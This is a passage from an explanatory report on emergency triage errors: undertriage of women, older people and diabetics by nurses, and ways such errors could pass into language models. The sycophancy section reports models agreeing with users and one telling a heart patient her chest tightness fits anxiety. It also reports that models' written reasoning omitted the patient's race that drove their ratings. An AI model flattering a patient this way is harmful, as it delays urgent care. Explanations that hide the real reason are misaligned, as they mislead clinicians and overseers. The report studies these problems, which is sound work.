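These differences limit how large a case-mix effect could be. The invented AI advisor from before misses 5% of urgent cases with typical symptoms and 30% of the others. If heart attacks without chest pain count as atypical, it would miss 11.5% of women's heart attacks and about 10.3% of men's, based on the pooled figures from van Oosterhout and colleagues, in which 26% of women and 21% of men have no chest pain. The gap would be about 2.8 percentage points with the US registry's larger difference between the sexes. The registry's figures for diabetes would give a gap of about 2 points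 between people with and without the condition. The lack of chest pain alone would therefore be unlikely to explain a 10-point gap between women and men in an AI advisor's miss rates for heart attack.

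## How often human triage underrates these patients, and why

Nurses in one large California health system gave a middle or low priority to about a third of the adults who later needed critical treatment. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) covered 5,315,176 visits to 21 emergency departments between 2016 and 2020. Five emergency physicians and three nurses first agreed on a list of treatments that indicate critical illness, such as putting a patient on a ventilator. A program then compared each patient's triage level with the treatment that followed. For example, it counted a level 3 patient who later received one of the most critical treatments as undertriaged. Clinicians who checked 200 records without seeing the program's classifications reached the same result 96% of the time.

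By this measure, nurses chose the wrong level in 32.2% of visits. They rated patients as too urgent (overtriage) in 28.9% of visits and not urgent enough (undertriage) in 3.3%. The undertriage rate is low only because few visitors are critically ill. Nurses gave a level of 3, 4 or 5 to 34.1% of critically ill patients, including people with strokes who needed clot-dissolving drugs (level 4) and people in septic shock, a collapse in blood pressure caused by infection (level 3). Undertriage was three times as common in some departments as in others.

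The method relies on hindsight, so a patient who worsened without warning after triage can count as the nurse's error. It also misses patients whose illness nobody recognized, because they never received the critical treatment. For example, a woman who went home with an undiagnosed heart attack could count as correctly triaged.

### Delays in three emergencies

Sax and colleagues used the same method in their 2025 study of three emergencies: subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), a torn aorta and STEMI. The program classified 36.7% of the 5,929 patients as undertriaged. Nurses had rated 20.8% of the patients level 3 or less urgent, and had rated the rest of the undertriaged patients level 2 when the program classified them as level 1. If a STEMI patient arrived within an hour at the catheterization lab, where doctors reopen arteries, the program counted any rating except level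 1 as undertriage. It could therefore count a reasonable rating as an error because the patient was treated promptly.

The consequences varied by condition. The delays below compare undertriaged with correctly triaged patients, after adjustment for age, vital signs and other characteristics.

| Condition | Share at level 3 | Extra time to first key test | Extra time to first key medicine | Extra time in the department |
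|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subarachnoid hemorrhage | 39.2% | 2.4 minutes | 33.3 minutes | 7.7 minutes (could be chance) |
| Torn aorta | 30.4% | 8.9 minutes | 17.6 minutes | 64 minutes |
| STEMI | 16.1% | Under 1 minute | Not studied | Not studied |

The half-hour delay for hemorrhage patients was in ordering medicine to lower blood pressure, and doctors are unsure how much that medicine helps. The extra hour for patients with a torn aorta is more worrying. Sax and colleagues cite estimates that a tear near the heart kills between 0.5% and 2% of patients for every hour after symptoms begin. If undertriage delayed surgery by a full hour, roughly 5 to 20 more of every 1,000 such patients could die. The researchers did not measure deaths, so this is only an indication of the possible harm.

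### Older people

In small studies from around 2010, triage appeared to underrate older patients alarmingly often. Platts-Mills, Travers and colleagues (2010), in *Accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index triage instrument*, reviewed the records of 782 patients aged 65 and over at one US hospital. Of the 26 who needed an immediate lifesaving intervention, nurses gave only 11 (42.3%) level 1, the most urgent rating. They gave another nine level 2, which should also keep a patient out of the waiting room, and six level 3. If level 2 counts as urgent, the miss rate was 23%. With so few patients, either percentage could easily be off by 15 points or more.

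Grossmann, Zumbrunn and colleagues (2012), in *At Risk of Undertriage?*, found a similar result in 519 older patients in Basel, where level 1 included 46.2% of those who needed a lifesaving intervention. Two experts read the triage nurses' notes, chose a level themselves, and judged that the nurses had undertriaged 117 patients (22.5%). About a fifth of these errors had little to do with danger, because the nurse had only underestimated how many tests and treatments the patient would use, which is the difference between levels 3, 4 and 5.

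Neither study included younger patients, so neither could show whether nurses do worse with older ones. *Accuracy of Emergency Severity Index in older adults* (Kemp, Alakare and colleagues, 2022) compared 2,370 patients aged 65 and over with 3,141 younger adults at a Finnish hospital. Among patients who needed intensive or similar care, nurses gave a level of 1 or 2 to 73.3% of the older ones and 61.8% of the younger ones. The difference could have been due to chance.

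*Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index* (Nguyen, November 2026) made a much larger comparison, using 418,025 visits to a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. It counted patients as critical if they died in the hospital or reached intensive care within 24 hours. Nurses had given a level of 3, 4 or 5 to 11.1% of critical patients aged 80 and over and 14.0% of those aged 18 to 64, so the miss rate was lower for the oldest patients.

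Even so, older visitors were more likely to be among the patients nurses missed. About one in eight visits by people aged 80 and over ended in a critical outcome, compared with one in 26 for adults under 65. Nurses underrated about 142 critical patients per 10,000 visits in the older group and 55 per 10,000 in the younger group. Among patients rated level 3, about 3.3% of the oldest had a critical outcome, compared with 0.9% of the younger adults.

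Nurses in Boston were already more cautious with older patients. Among patients who did not become critically ill, they gave a level of 1 or 2 to about half of those over 80 but to less than a third of those under 65. This caution kept the miss rate down but did not make up for the difference in risk. The levels were also less accurate at separating critical from noncritical patients in the older group. The chance that a randomly chosen critical patient had a more urgent level than a randomly chosen noncritical one (counting ties as half) was 82% for adults under 65 and 75% for those over 80.

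The 2023 study by Sax and colleagues also found less undertriage among older patients. After adjustment, visitors aged 80 and over had a 34% lower risk of undertriage than visitors under 30. Both studies may underestimate how often very old people are undertriaged, because doctors and families sometimes decide against intensive care for a frail patient. If that patient's triage level was too low, no critical treatment follows to reveal it. These decisions can't fully explain why the levels ranked older patients less well, because Nguyen also found poorer ranking when he counted only deaths.

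### Women

Women having a heart attack are more likely than men to be misdiagnosed at first. The British Heart Foundation's *Women are 50% more likely than men to be given incorrect diagnosis* describes research on 564,412 patients in the UK's national heart attack register. Almost a third had an initial diagnosis that differed from the final one, and the chance of this was 50% higher for women than for men. Wu, Gale and colleagues (2018) report in *Impact of initial hospital diagnosis on mortality for acute myocardial infarction* that patients first diagnosed with something else received recommended treatment less often and died more often. Hospitals record the initial diagnosis at admission, so these errors happen after triage.

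Sending the patient home is a rarer and more dangerous mistake. Pope, Aufderheide and colleagues (2000), in *Missed diagnoses of acute cardiac ischemia in the emergency department*, followed 10,689 people who came in with chest pain or other symptoms that suggested a heart problem. About 17%, or roughly 1,800 people, had a heart attack or unstable angina. Doctors sent home 2.1% of the patients with heart attacks, and those patients' odds of dying were nearly twice those of the patients who stayed. The missed patients tended to be women under 55 or members of ethnic minorities, to be breathless rather than in pain, or to have a normal-looking electrocardiogram. However, the doctors must have missed fewer than 40 heart attacks, too few to separate the effect of being a woman under 55 from the effect of being breathless with any confidence. The study also predates today's more sensitive troponin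 tests.

The most informative data on how women are triaged come from Western Australia. *Short‐Term Outcomes and Sex‐Based Analysis Following Chest Pain Presentations to Emergency Departments* (Stewart, Lu and colleagues, 2026) linked the emergency, hospital and death records of 64,404 adults. Australian guidance puts chest pain that sounds cardiac in triage category 2, so assessment and treatment should start within 10 minutes. Nurses put 85.2% of the patients in that category. Men were more than twice as likely as women to be put in category 1, and women were more likely to be put in category 3 or 4.

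The researchers then paired women with men of similar age and medical history. They also made a separate set of 1,213 pairs in which both patients had an acute coronary syndrome or died within 30 days.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Matched patients in categories 3 to 5 | 12.5% | 14.5% |
| Matched patients with an acute coronary syndrome or death within 30 days | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| Matched patients with such an outcome who were in categories 3 to 5 | 2.3% | 3.6% |

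Nurses rated women as less urgent, but women were also half as likely to have a bad outcome. Among the patients who did have one, triage categories did not differ significantly between the sexes (p = 0.14), but that doesn't show that nurses treated the sexes equally. They gave one of the three lowest categories to 44 of these women and 28 of these men. By a rough calculation, the numbers are compatible with anything from no difference to a gap of nearly 3 percentage points. A 3-point gap would matter to the women affected, but it is far smaller than one might expect from a 50% higher risk of misdiagnosis.

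The Australian study can't show what happens to women with less familiar symptoms. It included patients with chest pain and apparently some with only shortness of breath, but it would have excluded a woman whose only symptoms were exhaustion and nausea.

Two US studies found that women with chest pain got lower priority than men, but neither focused on seriously ill patients. *Patient Demographic Factors in Emergency Department Triage Acuity and Care Timeliness*, a 2026 conference abstract, covers 5,788 adults under 65. Women's odds of getting level 2 rather than the less urgent level 3 were 0.88 times men's, after adjustment for age, vital signs and other factors. TCTMD's *Acute MI Workup in Emergency Departments Varies by Sex and Race* describes a study of 4,152 visits by adults aged 18 to 55. Clinicians saw the men sooner and, as Physician's Weekly reports, admitted them more often. Only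 1.4% of the patients in that study had a heart attack, so the gap in waiting times mostly concerns people who did not have one. The gap could be harmless, harmful or justified by risk.

Across all complaints in the Californian data, women had a 19% lower adjusted risk of undertriage than men. Nurses may have rated women's illnesses more accurately, or fewer women may have received the critical treatments that the program needed to detect an error. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, so the result is no reason to dismiss what other researchers have found about heart attacks.

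### People with diabetes

There is very little direct evidence on how triage nurses rate people with diabetes. The most useful figure comes from the 2023 Californian study, where people taking insulin or a sulfonylurea (a pill that makes the body release more insulin) had a 30% higher adjusted risk of undertriage. These medicines are an imperfect marker of diabetes because many people with the condition take neither.

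Much of the 30% seems to come from low blood sugar, so it doesn't prove that nurses overlook painless heart attacks in people with diabetes. Insulin and sulfonylureas can push blood sugar dangerously low, and doctors treat this with an injection of concentrated dextrose. The program classed dextrose as a critical medicine, so a level 3 patient who received it counted as undertriaged. This happened in 11,984 visits, and in 6,359 of those the patient was taking insulin or a sulfonylurea.

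In the published totals, nurses undertriaged 4.7% of visits by people on these medicines and 3.2% of other visits, a ratio of 1.47. Without the dextrose cases, the rates would be about 3.5% and 3.0%, a ratio of 1.14. This suggests that low blood sugar accounts for most of the raw difference, but the calculation is rough. It ignores age and other illnesses, and some of the dextrose patients may have been undertriaged for another reason as well. Sax and colleagues propose that the computer system flag these medicines at triage, which would help nurses think of low blood sugar. The figures don't show whether nurses also miss more heart attacks or infections in people with diabetes.

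### Unusual symptoms

Heart attacks are harder for nurses to recognize when patients lack the textbook symptom, chest pain. In *Accuracy in ED Triage for Symptoms of Acute Myocardial Infarction*, a study of 286 patients with symptoms of a heart attack, nurses chose the right triage level 54% of the time. The presence of chest pain was one of the few things that predicted a correct choice, while years of nursing experience did not. The three emergencies in the 2025 Californian study show a similar pattern. Most patients with a STEMI had chest pain as a main complaint, but only 47.9% of those with a torn aorta did, and only 45.8% of those with a hemorrhage had a headache. Nurses gave level 3 about twice as often to patients with a torn aorta or a hemorrhage as to patients with a STEMI.

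That difference between conditions can itself produce a gap between women and men. Women made up 60.5% of the patients with a hemorrhage, a kind of stroke, but only 29.1% of those with a STEMI, so a larger share of women than men had the condition that nurses most often underrated. Even if nurses had treated the sexes exactly alike within each condition, about 23.6% of the women would have had a level of 3, compared with 19.4% of the men, a case-mix effect of about 4 percentage points.

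*The Norwegian national trauma registry* reports that 29.7% of severely injured women and 21.7% of severely injured men were undertriaged in 2023, meaning that no trauma team was waiting at the first hospital. The gap is probably due to how the patients were hurt. *Right patient to the right place*, a study of a training program for ambulance crews, found that minor falls caused 11% of women's injuries and 2% of men's, and it cites earlier work that attributes women's higher undertriage to such falls. A fall from standing height sounds less serious than a car crash, even when it causes the same bleeding. Of the 38 undertriaged patients who died in Norway, 36 were over 64 and 37 had low-energy falls.

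### Lower average risk

Women may get lower priority partly because their average risk is lower. In the matched Australian patients, about 90 of every 1,000 men had an acute coronary syndrome or died within 30 days, compared with 44 of every 1,000 women. A nurse who knew only a patient's sex and complaint would be right to worry more about a man than a woman.

Other women's low risk does not help a woman who is having a heart attack. If nurses lower the priority of every woman with chest pain because most of them are well, the 44 who are ill will wait longer than men with the same illness. The problem may be worst for younger women, whose average risk is lowest, and it fits the pattern of missed heart attacks that Pope and colleagues found.

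Lower average risk can't explain why nurses would underrate older people, who are in more danger than younger people with the same complaint. In Boston, the triage level for the oldest patients did not rise enough to match their danger.

### Rules that rely on typical signs

One explanation is that the triage rules are better suited to younger adults. *The role of vital signs in predicting mortality risk in elderly patients* notes in its background that the ESI and other common triage systems were mainly designed for younger or general adult populations. For instance, the ESI uses the same vital-sign cutoffs for a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old. *Modification of the Emergency Severity Index Improves Mortality Prediction in Older Patients* reports that older patients are most often undertriaged at the step where the nurse considers vital signs.

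Nurses may also fail to follow the existing rules. Grossmann and colleagues thought this was the main problem in Basel, where most errors occurred because nurses neglected high-risk situations or misread vital signs. They concluded that the ESI itself works for older people. Platts-Mills and colleagues asked an expert nurse to reassess 50 of their cases. She disagreed with the original level in 17, and in 13 of those she thought it should have been more urgent.

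Grossmann, Zumbrunn and colleagues (2014), in *Undertriage in Older Emergency Department Patients*, gave the Basel nurses an hour of teaching on these mistakes to test whether ignorance was the cause. A year later, undertriage was 24%, no better than the 22.5% before. The nurses already knew most of the material, averaging 4.9 out of 6 on a test before the lesson and 5.3 after. But they had recorded a full set of vital signs for only 28 of 176 patients at level 3. They usually left out the breathing rate, which takes a minute to count by eye. When they counted it, their odds of choosing the right level were about 4.5 times as high.

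That association doesn't prove that counting breaths improves triage, because careful nurses may both count breaths and triage accurately. Grossmann and colleagues suspect that crowding matters too. A nurse who assigns level 2 has to find a bed at once, so in a full department she may be reluctant to assign it even when she knows the rule.

Nguyen could not reread the notes of missed cases, so his Boston data can't show how much of the underrating comes from the triage rules and how much from the way nurses apply them. Both may contribute. A rule that depends on spotting a "high-risk situation" works badly when the situation is hard to spot, and nurses in a busy department have little time to look for it.

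### Experiments that change only the patient

Hospital records can't isolate bias, because women and men with the same listed complaint may differ in ways the nurse could see but the records omit. An experiment avoids this problem by showing every participant the same case and changing only the patient's appearance. Coisy and colleagues (2024), in *Do emergency medicine health care workers rate triage level of chest pain differently*, did this with 1,563 emergency physicians, trainee physicians and nurses. Each participant read a standard case of chest pain with a randomly chosen picture of the patient. The eight pictures showed a man or a woman of White, Black, North African or Southeast Asian appearance. The participant then chose a priority from 1 (immediate treatment) to 5 (able to wait up to two hours).

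When the picture showed a man, 62% of participants chose one of the two most urgent levels, compared with 49% when it showed a woman. This difference of 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 18) is unlikely to be due to chance. Participants also chose an urgent level less often for Black patients (47%) than for White patients (58%). Results for patients of Southeast Asian and North African appearance were close to those for White patients.

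The experiment shows that a patient's appearance alone can change the rating, though not necessarily that the difference by sex was irrational. The participants may have known that men with chest pain are more often having a heart attack and rated them accordingly, as the Australian figures would suggest. But a priority of 3 or lower is hard to defend for a woman whose pain may come from her heart, because triage guidance calls for rapid assessment of such pain in either sex. It is hard to think of a medical reason for rating Black patients lower.

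The effect is also much larger than in real departments. In Western Australia, nurses put 87.5% of matched men and 85.5% of matched women in the two most urgent categories, a gap of 2 points compared with 13 in the experiment. The comparison is loose because the patients, scales and staff all differed. Still, most Australian nurses gave chest pain the category the guidance recommends, while participants in the experiment were split almost evenly between urgent and less urgent levels. A clear rule for a familiar symptom may leave little room for appearance to affect the decision. No such rule covers a woman of 78 who is tired, breathless and sick, so her nurse has to rely on judgment. The experiment can't show how much appearance matters in a case like hers, because every picture came with the same story of chest pain.

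## How human errors could enter a language model

A language model has no clinical experience of its own, so it can learn a human error only if the error affected its training material. The error could come from medical writing, hospital records or the people who rate the model's answers. The evidence is much better for some of these sources than for others.

### Textbooks and teaching cases

Textbooks, exam questions and patient leaflets repeat the same symptom lists, and the list for a heart attack usually starts with chest pain. A model that learns to predict the next word will strongly associate chest pain with heart attacks. It will probably have been trained on far fewer passages in which tiredness and nausea turn out to be a heart attack. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) adds that this kind of training teaches a model to continue the text it is given, but not to detect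 what is missing. A woman who writes only that she feels tired and sick may get an answer about those symptoms, with no question about her breathing.

Doctors also give textbook symptoms too much weight, and their notes could reinforce the pattern. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large US hospital. They trained an algorithm to predict from patients' records who had a blocked heart artery, and compared its predictions with doctors' decisions to order a stress test or a catheterization, which looks for the blockage directly. At the same predicted risk, patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested. Doctors gave extra weight mainly to symptoms that are more common in people with a blockage than in others. Nausea and dizziness are not among those symptoms, but they were the main complaint of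 some patients with a blockage.

There is little direct evidence that symptom lists cause errors in language models. GPT-4 did worse on less typical cases in the study by Shikino and colleagues, which fits this explanation, but such cases are harder for anyone. Models also train on papers and handbooks that warn about painless heart attacks. A proper test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on many more unusual cases, and compare which cases they miss.

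### How often each group gets a disease

Models also learn from medical writing which diseases are common in which patients, which is useful, but they can exaggerate these patterns. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, asked a small open model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, to invent patients with particular diseases. Women made up 94% of its multiple sclerosis cases, compared with about 76% of real US cases, and 98% of its sarcoidosis cases, compared with about 64%. For some other diseases, the model overrepresented men.

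The cases a model invents may overstate the problem. If someone asks a thousand times for one example of a patient with multiple sclerosis, a model that always picks the most likely sex will describe a thousand women, even if it has correctly learned that 76% of patients with the disease are women. Triage also requires estimating how likely a particular patient is to have a disease, while invented cases show which traits the model gives to someone who already has it.

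Still, exaggerating the difference in risk between men and women could change the advice. In the matched Australian patients with chest pain, the 30-day risk was about 90 in 1,000 for men and 44 in 1,000 for women. Mullainathan and Obermeyer note that widely used rules recommend considering heart tests once the 30-day risk of a serious cardiac event reaches about 2%, or 20 in 1,000. Both groups exceed that threshold. But if a model estimated the men's risk correctly and put it at five times the women's instead of twice, its estimate for women would be 18 in 1,000, just below the threshold. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) attributes diagnostic substitution, in which a model chooses a less urgent diagnosis for the same symptoms because of who the patient is, to disease frequencies.

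### Triage records and the Bordeaux experiment

A hospital that trains a model on its own triage decisions teaches it the nurses' errors along with their skill. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way to find out whether the decisions were biased. They used adult emergency visits to Bordeaux University Hospital from 2016 to 2021. They left out cases specific to one sex, such as pregnancy. They also left out patients at triage level 1, because staff often rush them to treatment without recording a level. That left 144,888 visits, half for training and half for testing.

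The researchers fine-tuned Mistral NeMo, a general language model with 12 billion parameters, to predict the level each nurse had chosen. The model received the notes, the vital signs, the patient's age and sex, and some facts about the nurse. Its predictions and the nurses' choices had a weighted kappa of 0.72. Weighted kappa measures agreement, counting large disagreements more heavily, and is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Published values for pairs of human experts range from 0.61 to 0.81, so the model agreed with the nurses about as well as one expert agrees with another.

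The next experiment was a swap test, which gives a model the same case twice with one patient attribute changed. Another language model rewrote all 72,444 test records to switch the patient's sex. Two reviewers, one of them an emergency physician, checked 500 of the rewritten records and rated none as a failure. The urgency rating changed in 8.4% of pairs, a share called the flip rate. The female version got the less urgent rating in about 4.75% of pairs and the male version in about 3.65%, a difference of 1.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 1.3).

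The researchers repeated the experiment with 76,432 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database of records from a Boston hospital. The flip rate was 28% and the net difference was 2.2 points, again to women's disadvantage. The Boston notes came from discharge summaries, which doctors write after the visit, so they are a less accurate record of what the triage nurse knew.

These effects are small. In Bordeaux, the female version's average rating was 0.011 levels less urgent, which Guerra-Adames and colleagues consider unlikely to matter for any individual patient. The difference was largest at level 3, the middle of the scale. Words such as pain, nausea, vomiting and weakness were common in the notes of patients whose ratings changed, but the researchers counted words without comparing groups of complaints.

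Several further tests suggest that the bias came from the hospital records, though none of them settles it:

- A much smaller model, trained from scratch on Bordeaux records alone, showed much of the same bias. Changing men to women lowered urgency more often than the reverse swap did, by 1.0 point compared with 1.1 for the fine-tuned model. Changing women to men raised urgency more often than the reverse swap did, but by only 0.4 points compared with 1.0. General pretraining may therefore have added something, although the two models also differed in size and design.
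- The bias appeared in cases that female nurses had triaged and was close to zero in cases that male nurses had triaged. Random noise in the model would be unlikely to follow the nurse's sex. But male nurses had handled only about 15,000 of the test cases, against 53,000 for female nurses, so their result is less certain.
- In Boston, the researchers removed every mention of sex and retrained the model. The gap between male and female patients' average predicted levels fell from 0.033 to 0.0005, and agreement with the nurses rose slightly. They did not try this with the French data.

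One result is a reason for caution about the method. When the researchers hid the sex field and changed only the wording of the notes, ratings moved towards greater urgency by 10 to 12 points, whichever way they swapped the sex. A bias against women can't explain a shift in the same direction for both swaps, so it's more likely that altering the record affects the model in ways unrelated to sex. The main result averages the two directions, which should cancel most of this effect, but the remaining difference of 1 point is small compared with the original shift.

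Guerra-Adames and colleagues also argue that real differences in how ill men and women are can't explain the gap, because both versions in a pair describe the same case. This argument goes too far. Nurses may rate men as more urgent because of men's higher average risk, and a model trained on those decisions will do the same. The swap test shows that a patient's sex changes the rating. Deciding whether that change is an error requires patients' outcomes or a blind review by clinicians, and the study had neither. The test would also miss any bias in how nurses write up women's symptoms, since the rewritten record keeps the same description.

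The Bordeaux experiment is the best evidence that a language model can learn from human triage decisions to treat groups of patients differently. It is weaker evidence about public chatbots, because hospitals keep triage records private and general models have probably been trained on few of them.

### Why agreement with human triage is a poor yardstick

Researchers often score models by how closely they match clinicians. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) scored seven models against the ESI levels that 25 emergency physicians had assigned to 39,375 patients on arrival at a hospital in Thessaloniki. The models received each patient's age and symptoms, plus vital signs and level of consciousness if the doctors had recorded them.

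| Model | Weighted kappa | Exact agreement with doctors |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.467 | 59.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 48.0% |
| Qwen | 0.304 | 36.7% |
| Grok | 0.261 | 34.2% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 | 39.5% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1% |

Even the choice of statistic changes the ranking. GPT-5 Instant came last on weighted kappa but beat three other models on exact agreement.

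More seriously, the researchers judged the models' triage only against the doctors' levels and did not follow the patients to learn who had been in danger. On average, all seven models rated patients as more urgent than the doctors did, by 0.15 to 0.74 of a level. Nedos and colleagues call this overtriage, but some of those patients may have been sicker than their doctors realized.

Choosing a model by how often it agrees with doctors can favor the one that misses more patients in danger. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients are in danger, and doctors underrate the danger to 10 of them. One model copies every decision the doctors made, so it has 100% agreement and misses the same 10 patients. Another recognizes 8 of those 10 and otherwise copies the doctors, so it has 99.2% agreement and misses 2.

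The Bordeaux model's kappa of 0.72 is far higher than any in the Thessaloniki study, but its training had rewarded it for matching the nurses, whether or not they were right. The Thessaloniki study can't show whether any of its models assesses women differently from men, because the researchers did not include the patients' sex in the information they gave the models. They also did not report separate results for older adults.

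### Selective labels

Using diagnoses instead of triage levels avoids some of these problems but creates another. Records have selective labels when they show the true diagnosis only for patients someone chose to test. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women arrive with vague symptoms such as tiredness and nausea, and 50 in each group are having a heart attack. Clinicians test 60% of the men and 30% of the women, choosing at random within each group, and the test is always right.

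| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Actual heart attacks | 50 | 50 |
| Heart attacks the tests find | 30 | 15 |
| Heart attacks recorded as something else | 20 | 35 |
| Actual risk | 5% | 5% |
| Risk according to the records | 3% | 1.5% |

A model that learns from these records will treat vague symptoms as half as dangerous in women as in men. Testing it against the same records will also hide many of its mistakes. If the model flags 12 of the 15 women with a recorded heart attack and 7 of the 35 whose heart attack nobody found, it will appear to have missed 3 out of 15, or 20%, when it actually missed 31 out of 50, or 62%.

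Training only on tested patients would give the right answer in this example because the clinicians chose whom to test at random, but real clinicians test the patients who worry them. Mullainathan and Obermeyer ran into this problem when they applied their algorithm to high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested. It predicted 2,738 positive results, about ten times the number doctors had found in that part of the data. The doctors had seen reassuring signs that were missing from the algorithm's data. When the researchers added electrocardiograms for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of those patients. So a model can underestimate danger if developers count untested patients as healthy, and overestimate it if they leave those patients out.

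Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days to find out which of them had been in danger. In the group with the highest predicted risk, 15.6% died, had a dangerous heart rhythm or had a late diagnosis of heart damage, compared with 1.1% of all untested patients. Many of these high-risk patients had not even had an electrocardiogram, which suggests that nobody had suspected a heart problem, rather than that doctors had recognized the danger and judged them too frail for treatment. The researchers also compared shifts with different testing rates. Among the highest-risk patients, those who arrived during the shifts with the highest testing rates were about a third less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the shifts with the lowest.

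This is strong evidence that hospital records include patients whose heart disease was missed. It is less clear whether the disease was missed more often in women. Doctors at this hospital tested women and older patients slightly more than their predicted risk justified, the opposite of the pattern in the invented example. That average covers all symptoms, so doctors could still have tested too few women with vague symptoms. The study also excluded everyone aged 80 or over. It used a risk algorithm to examine doctors' decisions, not a language model's, so any effect of missing diagnoses on a language model's advice is an inference.

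### People who prefer a reassuring answer

To refine a chatbot with human ratings, developers have people choose the better of two answers to the same question. They train a separate reward model to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model can learn to score answers higher just for agreeing. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this training increases agreement when agreeable answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring ones.

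Some data on raters' choices support this. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of preference data from Anthropic, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. But ratings may not be the only cause. One team found the same tendency to agree with users in models that had not yet been trained on ratings, although a later test of OpenAI's models did not reproduce the finding.

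Triage can go wrong when a patient has already put her symptoms down to stress or anxiety, as some of the women in the VIRGO interviews had. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) gives an example of how a model might respond. A patient with heart disease mentions chest tightness and asks whether it is really anxiety. The model replies that the symptoms fit anxiety very well, then lists warning signs that would need emergency care. Clinicians judged this a triage mistake because the patient's symptoms already called for urgent care, but the model advised it only if the warning signs appeared. A single example can't show that human ratings caused the mistake.

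There is also evidence that models can resist. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a set of simulated emergency consultations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3 mini followed medical guidelines every time, even though they were instructed to be empathetic.

Ratings could also affect how a model weighs a missed emergency against a needless trip to the hospital. Suppose a missed emergency is *R* times as bad as a needless trip, and the chance of an emergency is *p*. Staying at home has an expected cost of *pR*, and going has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, so the patient should go when

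*p* > 1 / (1 + *R*).

If a missed emergency is *R* times as bad as a needless visit, a patient should seek emergency care when the chance of an emergency is above 50% for an *R* of 1, or about 9% for an *R* of 10. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked models separately for the probability of an emergency and for a recommendation, then estimated the *R* that best fitted both answers. *R* differed between models and even between reasoning settings of the same model, but by default all the models gave missed emergencies more weight than needless visits. This counts against the idea that human ratings have made models generally too reassuring, although ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, was much less cautious in an earlier test with the same cases. The method doesn't reveal which part of training produced the weighting. Of the ways human errors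 could enter a model, this one has the least evidence connecting it to worse advice for a particular group of patients.

### Where a model stores sex and race

Researchers can also look inside a model to see where information about a patient affects its output. Ahsan and colleagues recorded the internal activity that the word "Male" produced in OLMo and copied it into the model while it was generating a fictional patient with multiple sclerosis. When they amplified this activity at a single middle layer, every fictional patient became a man, and little else changed. Race was harder to alter because information about it was spread over more layers.

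The same technique affected medical judgments. The researchers removed all signs of sex from 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, then inserted the model's internal activity for "male" or "female". The model classified the patient as at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often when they inserted "female". In a case of worsening cough and low oxygen, the correct diagnosis moved by an average of a quarter of a place in the model's ranked list. The experiments covered one small model and did not include triage decisions.

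Information about race and ethnicity can be hard to remove from a model even after it is found. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) looked for units that respond to race and ethnicity in three open models, using real clinical notes and other text. Reversing the activity of these units changed some biased predictions but left large effects in place. Some units also responded to countries, languages or surnames, so deleting the word "Black" or "Asian" from a record may not prevent a model from detecting a patient's background.

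Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found a feature in two of Google's small Gemma 2 models that responded to "African American" and also to mentions of cocaine and prison. When they turned the feature up, the share of patients rated likely to become belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Turning it off made the models' invented cases less stereotyped but helped less with realistic clinical tasks.

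The researchers changed only race, yet the models' written reasoning never mentioned it. If the same holds for sex and age, a reader can't tell from a chatbot's explanation whether it told a woman to rest because of her symptoms or her sex.

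## Do language models miss emergencies that do not look like the textbook?

A chatbot's explanation may leave out the real reason for its advice, so researchers have to look for weaknesses by testing it on cases with known answers. One possible weakness, which older systems appear to have had, is in recognizing unusual symptoms in patients of any sex, age or race. Recent models do very well on textbook emergencies and worse on some that are still at an early stage, but researchers have not yet tested them on typical and atypical versions of the same illness.

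### GPT-4 and 25 cases that had misled doctors

Shikino and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a single day in March 2024. Their 25 cases came from a Japanese medical journal, and doctors had at first misdiagnosed the patients. GPT-4 received the full history, examination findings and laboratory results, and had to list possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. The fall in accuracy from 67% to 17% rests on very few cases:

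| How typical the case was | Cases | Correct diagnosis among the first five |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to typical | 6 | 4 (67%) |
| Somewhat atypical | 9 | 4 (44%) |
| More atypical | 4 | 1 (25%) |
| Markedly atypical | 6 | 1 (17%) |

The published figures are also inconsistent about one case. The paper's summary table counts four correct answers in the most typical group, but its list of individual cases shows five, which matches its overall total of 11 out of 25. If the count is five, the two more typical groups did better than the two less typical ones, and the difference is just statistically significant (p = 0.048). If it is four, the difference is not significant on the same test (p is about 0.10).

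GPT-4's individual answers don't follow a simple pattern. Its first suggestion was correct for an ectopic pregnancy in a 21-year-old woman and a stroke in a 62-year-old man. It didn't list appendicitis in a 45-year-old man, a bleeding stomach ulcer in an 86-year-old woman or an infected heart valve in another 45-year-old man. The researchers asked only for diagnoses, and a wrong diagnosis can still lead to the right advice. For example, a model that mistakes a torn aorta for a heart attack will still send the patient to the hospital.

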